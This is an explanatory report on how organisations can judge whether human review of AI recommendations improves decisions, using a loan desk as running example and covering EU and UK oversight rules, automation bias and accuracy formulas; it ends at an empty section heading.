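# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions in organisations: how to judge whether it improves them

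## The decision, the AI recommendation and the person who reviews it

Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions means assigning people to monitor an AI system and to step in when its output, or how someone uses it, would cause harm or error. An AI-assisted decision concerns one case (a loan, an insurance claim, a diagnosis, a job application, a benefit payment) in which an AI system gives a recommendation, a score or a draft and a person can still affect the outcome. The reviewer is the person who checks the output and may change it.

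Organisations that work this way commonly say that the review improves their decisions. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on automated decisions, that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. It also warns that organisations should not use the person to deflect blame for what the system does.

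### The loan desk

According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Americans fifty years ago typically applied for a loan in person, and a loan officer decided whether to approve it and at what price. Over the last twenty years, online lenders have handed much of that work to machine-learning models, which reduce or remove the officer's discretion. In business lending, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score applicants and draft the loan memo before the request reaches the bankers, often at banks that have not updated their own rules.

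An old-fashioned credit score shows what such a tool does. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes the method in a March 2007 chapter of its credit card examination manual. A modeller takes a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 refused applications. The modeller looks for facts that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as earlier repayments, current debt and time with the present employer, and gives each possible answer points. A new applicant's points add up to a score. The bank chooses a cut-off, lends to applicants who score at or above it and refuses the rest. Machine-learning models replace the table of points with a far more complicated calculation, but a lender can still use a cut-off to turn their output into a recommendation.

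Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. An AI system recommends approving or refusing each one. A loan officer opens the file, sees the recommendation and decides, and nothing happens to the applicant until then. This loan desk is the running example from here on.

The desk is a case of decision support, in which the system recommends and a person decides. Under full automation, the same system would send out approvals and refusals without anyone reading the files. One lender can do both. The FDIC describes banks that set a band of scores and have a person look again at applicants who fall inside it. British finance also has mixed arrangements. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they already used AI. A legal summary of the survey, JD Supra's *Regulators Publish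 Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*, reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that people oversaw the critical or ambiguous decisions. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often the people changed anything.

Decision support can also turn into automation without any change in job titles. If the loan officer accepted all 1,000 recommendations without reading a file, the applicants would get the same decisions as under full automation. The EDPS briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such decisions. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Under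 European guidance, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) reproduces in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the output without any actual influence on the result.

The Durham officers may have agreed with the tool so often because they had stopped thinking, or because the tool was good and they were careful. To tell which, one would have to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong.

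### Why organisations add a reviewer

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person in an automated process. Several have little to do with accuracy. A person can slow the process down, protect the dignity of the people it affects, bear the liability, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear.

The most obvious reason to have a person review an AI recommendation is that the system makes mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. With no person involved, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check, charged them with fraud when they did not answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a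 person had reviewed. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve people in every fraud determination. But the audit was not an experiment, and the cases that went to a person may have been different to begin with. A process in which 44% of fraud findings are wrong is also still a very bad one.

Unusual cases are another reason to have a person review the recommendation. In the bank-loan scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a loan officer considers circumstances such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship before approving or overriding the recommendation. A model that learned from thousands of ordinary borrowers may treat a nurse who has just moved to a better-paid post as having an unstable job, but the officer can ring the new employer to check.

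Organisations also want somebody who can answer to the people affected by a decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a plain-language psychology article, reports that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a person takes part. They expect that a person could explain the outcome, might be open to persuasion, and could take the blame if something went wrong. Sometimes the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk.

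It matters which of these reasons a lender has in mind. An officer who explains refusals patiently may be worth employing even if no decision ever changes. But patient explanations are not evidence that review improves decisions, which depends on how the officer handles errors and unusual cases.

### Overrides and right answers

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI recommendation. Lenders distinguish two kinds. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a high-side override as refusing an applicant whom the system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one whom it would refuse.

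An override can be a correction or a mistake. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, describes a case where the model predicts, with some uncertainty, that a loan applicant is low risk, and the lender refuses the loan anyway. The lender may have relevant information that the model lacks, but may also be prejudiced or too averse to uncertain predictions. The bank's records would show the same entry in each case.

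Telling these apart requires ground truth, the independently established right answer used to score a decision. For a loan, the natural candidate is whether the borrower repaid, but banks have to choose what counts as a bad account. The FDIC manual notes that their definitions differ; for mainstream borrowers, the usual signs include a payment 90 days or more overdue, or a debt that the bank has written off. The answer also comes late, since a loan approved today may not go bad until next year.

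The harder problem is that a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Modellers fill the gap with reject inference, which means making assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved. The FDIC explains that banks accept this because lending to people they would otherwise refuse, just to improve a model, would cost too much. As a result, a bank sees a default when an officer wrongly approves an application, but it can't see when an officer wrongly refuses one. When an officer refuses an applicant whose score was high enough for approval, which is called a high-side override, the refusal itself prevents the bank from finding out whether it was right.

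### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The loan officer sees "approve", skims the file, and misses that the payslips do not match the income on the form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to fear that bored staff will miss mistakes by models that are right most of the time.

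Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, which means rejecting algorithmic advice more than its accuracy warrants. An old trade article on BankersOnline describes loan officers who are reluctant to rely on credit scores because they are used to trusting their instincts. Those instincts can be dangerous, according to the article, because an officer may override a refusal for a 37-year-old white man he feels he knows but might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

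Researchers have found signs of both. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, and other work that found frequent overrides. The 7% figure is hard to interpret on its own because participants who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change their predictions. The two definitions imply that no general instruction to trust the system more or less can be right for every reviewer. Telling officers to be suspicious may help them catch bad recommendations but also lead them to reject good ones.

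### Bainbridge's ironies

Some of the difficulty comes from the reviewer's job itself and would affect anyone who held it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this point about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice, and both manual skill and working knowledge fade with disuse. Watching for rare faults is also hard, and Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether a system is doing a job well when the company installed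 it because it does that job better than they do.

Much of this also applies to lending. If a lender lets the model settle the clear applications, the officer is left with the doubtful ones, and an officer who has never decided ordinary applications alone has little to compare them with. The In-Mind article makes the same point with an imaginary hospital tool that is right in 90% of cases where doctors are right in 80%. It raises the question of how often those doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

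But several of the problems Bainbridge describes in control rooms come from time pressure, and a loan file can usually wait an hour. Bainbridge concludes that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The loan officer may also have information that the model never received, so an officer who is less accurate overall can still be right in some of the cases where the model is wrong.

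### The claim to be judged

When a lender says that its loan officer makes the AI-assisted decisions better, it is committed to four things about the officer:

- the officer notices when a recommendation is wrong;
- the officer acts on it and turns it into a right decision;
- the officer leaves right recommendations alone;
- the officer has the time and the authority to do all of this.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks noticing into having the information, detecting it and interpreting it correctly. The payslip has to be in the file, and the officer has to look at it and understand that the figure on it is a problem.

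An officer may understand the case and still sign off on the AI recommendation. The EDPS briefing observes that reviewers may hold back from overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. This is why Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role, as well as knowledge of the situation.

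Their account is about reducing risk, so a lender can learn less from it about leaving correct recommendations alone. Gaube and colleagues address this by ranking what oversight can achieve. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and it is harder still to intervene on wrong outputs while relying on sound ones, to the point where the person and system together outperform either alone. A lender's officer can be useful without reaching that last level, but the lender has to count the correct recommendations the officer wrongly changes as well as the wrong ones the officer corrects.

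Time and authority are the easiest things for an organisation to grant reviewers on paper and withhold in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to change a classification, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use sophisticated AI, matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

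The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns such lessons into conditions that an organisation can check: a task description that explicitly allows overrides, realistic time for each review, and a maximum workload per shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career when the reviewer has a throughput target. If a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS regards its design as deficient and holds that the organisation should not use it until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

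Each of the four conditions needs its own evidence. A loan officer might spot every bad recommendation in a training exercise but change none at work, because the manager counts how many files the officer finishes per hour. The following sections go through the steps of judging the claim in order. They start with stating exactly who reviews what and choosing a measure, then cover the evidence from experiments, field records, trust studies and surveys, and end with a direct test of the review step.

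## Stating the arrangement: in the loop, on the loop and other forms of review

A lender has to write down what a loan officer does before anyone can judge whether the officer improves decisions. Organisations often use only a label such as "human in the loop", but regulators, software vendors and researchers use the same labels for different jobs. Salgado-Criado (2025) writes in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that international policy documents call for human oversight without defining it in detail, which leaves companies and academics to interpret it.

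### The expert group's three terms

Much European guidance goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent High-Level Expert Group wrote. The group distinguished three approaches:

- Human-in-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", in the wording that a law firm's summary, Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
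- Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor the system in operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it. According to the paraphrase in AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, this can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion staff have, or making sure that they can ignore its decision.

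The first definition requires only a "capability", so an officer who could open any of the 1,000 loan files but opens none would still satisfy it. The definition also does not specify whether the person acts before or after the decision reaches the applicant.

Human-in-command concerns the lender's managers more than the officer, and a lender can combine it with either of the other approaches. For example, the managers might decide not to use the model for self-employed applicants, but to have an officer check its recommendations for everyone else.

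### One label for several jobs

Everyday business usage is narrower. *Human in the loop*, a typical glossary entry from t2informatik, uses "in the loop" when the system makes suggestions and people check, correct or approve them. It uses "on the loop" when the system runs largely by itself while people watch and step in if they see an anomaly or a risk. Many organisations also review results in aggregate. Someone at the lender might look at each branch's refusal rate every month without opening individual files, and neither label clearly covers that job.

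In the AESIA guide, which isn't legally binding, a person in the loop validates each action before it happens, while a person on the loop can reverse an action after the system has taken it. For high-risk uses, the guide usually recommends having a person in the loop, even when there are many cases, because a later reversal may not undo the harm to someone's rights.

Other fields use the terms differently again. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper on military command by Cowen and Williams (2021), a user in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a user on the loop controls only its planning. A supervisor who can only stop the automation would therefore be in the loop by their definition and on the loop by the glossary's. Credo AI, an AI governance company, defines people on the loop in *Human on the loop* as trainers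 who correct mistakes and provide labelled data so that the system improves. Someone could do that job well without changing the outcome for any current applicant.

From here on, human-in-the-loop means that a person acts on each case before the decision takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. These definitions do not cover how much time the person has or what they can see.

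### Separating the task from its oversight

The March 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues replaces the labels with a description of roles. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to somebody. A colleague who happens to notice a strange refusal isn't overseeing the system in this sense.

The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who do the task with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene in it, along with their goals, tools and organisational setting. In the paper's hospital example, the task is to find bleeding in a head scan. An AI tool highlights suspect regions, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and decides on treatment. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses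 and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

These are roles, and one person can hold several. The loan officer who decides each application is both doing the lending and overseeing the system. This matters for the lender's claim because the officer can also make mistakes and is badly placed to notice them. Somebody else has to look at the decisions that the officer and the system produce together.

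Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, into at least three kinds of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when the loan officer overrides one recommendation.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the work around it. A credit analyst might notice that defaults among self-employed borrowers have doubled since spring and have the model retrained.
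- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might find that the lender's refusals break a lending rule and order a change.

The boundary between systemic and compliance oversight is somewhat blurred. The paper describes compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but its example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to demand that developers retrain a model. This differs from systemic oversight mainly in the reason for stepping in.

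The previous section described three levels of ambition, which Gaube and colleagues call, from lowest to highest, handover, error detection and synergy. A lender should record which of these it wants, because they require different arrangements. For handover, the officer must be available when the system goes down and able to decide a file without a recommendation. For error detection, the officer needs some independent evidence, such as payslips, to check the recommendation against.

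Gaube and colleagues provide a template for applying the framework. For each kind of oversight, the organisation writes down what the overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do about a problem. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people formally held the oversight role and each might leave the responsibility to the other. This is a good reason to write arrangements down, but the exercise tested whether people could use the template and did not measure anyone's decisions.

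### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). It splits these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it (the lender, in the case of loan applications).

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to implement. It must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

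The article doesn't use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". It requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so AESIA's preference for checking every case goes further than the text. The article requires people to check every match only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

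Article 26 requires the organisation deploying the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the lender decides how many files an officer must finish in a day.

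Neither article applies to a loan desk yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June, still give that date. A month later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU's product-safety laws.

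Systems already in use get further relief. If a lender puts its scoring system into service before December 2027, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. For systems meant for public authorities, the European Union requires providers and deployers to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits office and a private lender may therefore run similar systems under different obligations for some years.

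The scope of the Act is also in dispute. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, opposes suggestions to exclude systems that use linear or logistic regression, which are fairly simple statistical methods. CDT Europe argues that such systems can seriously affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare. The outcome could decide whether Articles 14 and 26 apply to a lender with an older scoring model.

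Even where they apply, the articles set no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. From proof of compliance, an outsider could learn that the lender had appointed a trained officer with authority and that the software let the officer intervene, but not how often the officer was right.

### When a decision counts as automated

Some data protection rules depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. A lender therefore has a reason to say that an officer takes part, since the article doesn't cover decisions in which a person really participates. The European guidance described in the previous section rules out token participation, the easiest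 way to avoid the article, by requiring that the person have actual influence on the result.

British law has moved away from the EU's version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these have applied since 5 February 2026 and that they replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system that has safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

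The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
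- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants the person to apply these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some cases unchecked. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. In one of the guidance's examples, a bank's system raises customers' credit limits automatically, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO classes these decisions as solely automated. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement.

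Under the ICO's guidance, designing the system doesn't count as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. But the 2019 expert group included intervention during the design cycle in its definition of human-on-the-loop. A company could therefore meet the group's definition and still be making solely automated decisions under the ICO's guidance.

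The test is also easy to apply to the wrong decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to misjudge whether a person took part at the right point. Hiring is an obvious case. *AI and recruitment*, an article by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening tools a textbook example of automated decision-making. If a tool rejects 380 of 400 applicants and a recruiter interviews the other 20, the recruiter may choose carefully among those 20 but has had no part in the 380 rejections.

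The British test may still change. In spring 2026 the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in the year, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Another law firm, Kennedys, advises organisations in *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

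### "Meaningful" and "effective" oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight more strictly, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm, promoting fairness, or making decisions better and more reliable.

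The two definitions overlap a good deal. The first stresses the person's role and the second stresses the results, but both require some improvement, whereas the ICO's criteria do not. A loan officer could study every file, understand the model, use full authority to change its recommendations and still be wrong each time. That would count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance but not under the EDPS definition.

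An organisation that calls its oversight "meaningful" in the EDPS's sense is therefore claiming that the oversight improves decisions, and it needs evidence for that claim. If it means only that its officers satisfy the ICO's criteria, it can show this with job descriptions, training records and case logs.

"Effective" is equally imprecise. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but sets no measure of success. The EDPS presents its definitions as working terms and says that its briefing offers no legal interpretation, so a lender can't use them to settle what the law requires. The EDPS does usefully recommend that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process to be automated and oversee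 it accordingly.

### Writing the arrangement down

A usable description states who reviews, which cases they see, whether they judge before or after seeing the AI output, and what information, time and power they have. It should also say when a decision takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people easily confuse. At the loan desk, the prediction might be a 4% chance of default and the recommendation might be "approve". The decision happens when the lender commits itself, and execution happens when the money leaves its account. An officer who steps in after the decision may still be in time to stop the payment.

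The table gives these facts for two imaginary versions of the desk. Each version handles 1,000 applications a week, and each officer works 37.5 hours.

| Fact to record | Loan desk in the loop | Loan desk on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Four loan officers, each working alone | One loan officer |
| Which cases | All 1,000 | 50 that the system flags as unusual |
| When the decision takes effect | After the officer decides | When the system emails the applicant, before any review |
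| Order of judgement | The officer sees the recommendation on opening the file, before forming a view | The officer sees the system's decision first |
| Information | Application form, payslips, credit report, score and main reasons for it | The same for flagged files; for the rest, only daily totals of approvals and refusals |
| Time | 9 minutes a file | 30 minutes a flagged file, and 12.5 hours a week to watch the totals |
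| Power | Can approve or refuse against the recommendation without asking a manager | Can pause the system and reverse refusals; can reverse approvals until the lender pays out |
| Review in aggregate | A credit analyst checks defaults and overrides every month | The same |

The on-the-loop officer spends more than three times as long on each file reviewed but never opens the other 950. If one of those applicants has payslips that do not match the form, the officer can't discover it from the daily totals. The in-the-loop officers have every payslip in front of them, but only nine minutes per file to read it, check the recommendation and record a decision. The lender can't determine from the table which version leads to better decisions, because that depends on how the officers perform.

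The two desks also differ in law. If they were in Britain, the ICO's draft guidance would treat all 1,000 on-the-loop decisions as solely automated, including the 50 flagged ones, because the applicant hears the result before the officer opens the file. The lender could withhold those 50 results until the officer had decided the cases. Those decisions would then be in the loop, but the other 950 would still be on the loop, so the lender would need to describe each group separately.

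Some entries will turn out to be wrong, so the lender needs records to check them against. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the person took part in the decision, and the AESIA guide recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. If the lender also logs when officers open and close each file, it can compare the nine minutes in the table with the time officers actually spend. An average of forty seconds would mean that the table doesn't describe how the lender's reviews are actually done.

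## Choosing the measure: when review makes decisions better

A lender that has described its review step still has to choose what to compare it with. Its officers and AI system together might decide better than the officers alone, better than the system alone, or better than both.

### Better than what?

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose that officers would decide 900 of the 1,000 applications correctly without the system, that the system alone would decide 950 correctly, and that officers who see its recommendations decide about 946 correctly. The lender has augmentation, since its officers make about 46 fewer mistakes with the system, but not synergy, since the system alone would make about four fewer still.

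When this lender presents its officers as a safeguard, it implies that they improve the AI's decisions. It could truthfully claim only that the AI improves theirs. Even where the law requires a person to decide, comparing the reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone is worthwhile, because it shows how much the review improves or worsens decisions.

The opposite pattern also occurs. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared all three arrangements for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, they randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. In interim data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the share of the judge's decisions that were wrong. Following the recommendation automatically would have tended to produce more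 mistakes than the judge made.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two possible criteria for successful oversight. One is that a person with AI does better than the AI alone, and the other is that a person with AI does no worse than an unaided person. They asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings with advice from an AI system whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. While the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians who used it were right only 81% of the time. Once it began to fail, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians had done before seeing its advice. A hospital that used only the first criterion would have counted those later results as a success.

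### The accuracy of a reviewed system

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes for a decision with two possible answers. The final decision is right if the reviewer follows a right recommendation or overrides a wrong one, and wrong if the reviewer overrides a right recommendation or follows a wrong one.

Three numbers are enough to calculate how often that happens:

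- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right decisions.
- *w* is the wrong-override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong decisions.

The accuracy of the reviewed system is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Here *a*(1 − *w*) is the share of cases in which the reviewer leaves a right output alone, and (1 − *a*)*c* is the share in which the reviewer corrects a wrong one. Without review, accuracy is *a*. Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, that is, if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil.

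At the loan desk, the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 applications. Suppose the officers catch half of the 50 errors, which adds 25 right decisions, but also overturn 3% of the 950 right outputs, which removes 28.5. Accuracy then falls from 95% to 94.65%. Someone who heard only that the officers catch half of the system's errors, or only that they leave 97% of its right answers alone, would probably expect their review to improve decisions.

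Rearranging the condition shows that review makes the lender's decisions worse overall if the wrong-override rate exceeds *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table gives this limit for officers who catch half of all errors.

| AI accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Break-even wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
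| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

As the system becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change. An officer whose review improved decisions with last year's model may make them worse with this year's, even while working just as carefully.

How often reviewers override the system is, by itself, a poor measure of whether they improve its decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a reviewer who follows seven of its recommendations. Every final decision is right if the three overrides correct the AI's three errors, but only four are right if all three overrides replace correct recommendations. A reviewer who could not tell right from wrong recommendations, and followed 70% of each, would be right 58% of the time on average. If the AI does better than chance, a reviewer who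 cannot tell them apart will not beat it on average.

However, a very high override rate can show that review makes decisions worse. Their analysis implies that a reviewer who overrides more than 10% of the outputs of a 95% accurate system must do worse than the system. Of 1,000 outputs, only 50 are wrong, so even a reviewer who corrected all of them would also overturn more than 50 right ones. A lender can apply this test without knowing which overrides were right, but it needs a sound estimate of the system's accuracy. That estimate is hard to get when the lender sees repayment only for the loans it approves.

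When there are more than two possible answers, an override can replace one mistake with another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence.

Participants in this 2026 experiment saw the model's two candidate answers and adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A loan officer who sets interest rates could likewise notice that a recommended rate is wrong but replace it with another wrong one, which would not count towards the catch rate.

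### When some mistakes cost more

So far the sum has given a missed error and a wrong override equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes systems that check pills before a pharmacy hands them out. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a patient could get the wrong drug if an error is missed.

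Suppose a missed error at the loan desk costs ten units and a wrong override costs one. Without review, the 50 errors cost 500 units. With review, the 25 remaining errors cost 250 units and the wrong overrides cost 28.5, a total of 278.5. The officers' review therefore cuts the cost of mistakes by 44%, even though it makes decisions slightly less accurate. With these catch and wrong-override rates, review reduces that cost whenever a missed error costs more than 1.14 times as much as a wrong override.

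A lender that counts a missed error as ten times as bad as a wrong override has to justify that ratio, because the two can have the same consequence. The lender makes a bad loan if the officer agrees with a wrong recommendation to approve, and also if the officer overrides a correct recommendation to refuse. The ratio would make more sense where officers check only approvals, because a missed error there leads to a default, while a wrong override turns away a good customer.

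Where officers can change decisions in both directions, it is safer to weight each wrong final decision by how serious it is, whoever made it. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for bail. They add the share of cases in which the judge releases someone who then misbehaves to the share in which the judge imposes unnecessary cash bail, multiplying the second share by how serious that mistake is relative to the first. When they counted failure to appear in court as misbehaviour, the judge alone was preferable to the score alone if unnecessary bail was treated as at least 1.63 times as serious as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data were inconclusive.

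An organisation should therefore set the relative costs before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever ratio makes its reviewers look useful.

### Reviewing only some cases

Review also costs money, and some cases need it more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which ones to send to a person. Let *q* be the chance that the AI output is right, *r* the chance that the result is still wrong after review, *k* the cost of the review and *L* the loss from an error. Review lowers the expected loss only if

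*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

If an error costs $2,000, a review costs $20 and 4% of reviewed files are still wrong (*r* = 0.04), the threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 20/2,000, or 95%. The lender should send an officer only the files that the system has less than a 95% chance of getting right. The rule depends on a realistic value for *r*, which has to include the mistakes that officers introduce and may be higher for difficult files.

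If accuracy is all that matters, handing a group of cases to a person helps only if the person is more accurate than the model on that group, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves. In the paper's environmental case study, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved synergy by using human raters' answers for the cases where an AI was least confident. The AI judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. It was right on 87.7% of them, while the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had least confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters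 could also see search results and evidence that the AI had found, but not its verdict.

The first gain was about 1.6 percentage points overall, because the raters did 10.8 points better on 14.6% of the sentences. A lender should not expect the same gain from a single officer, because the raters' individual answers were less accurate than their majority vote. The lender would also need a confidence score that picks out the cases the system is likely to get wrong.

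### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to intervene

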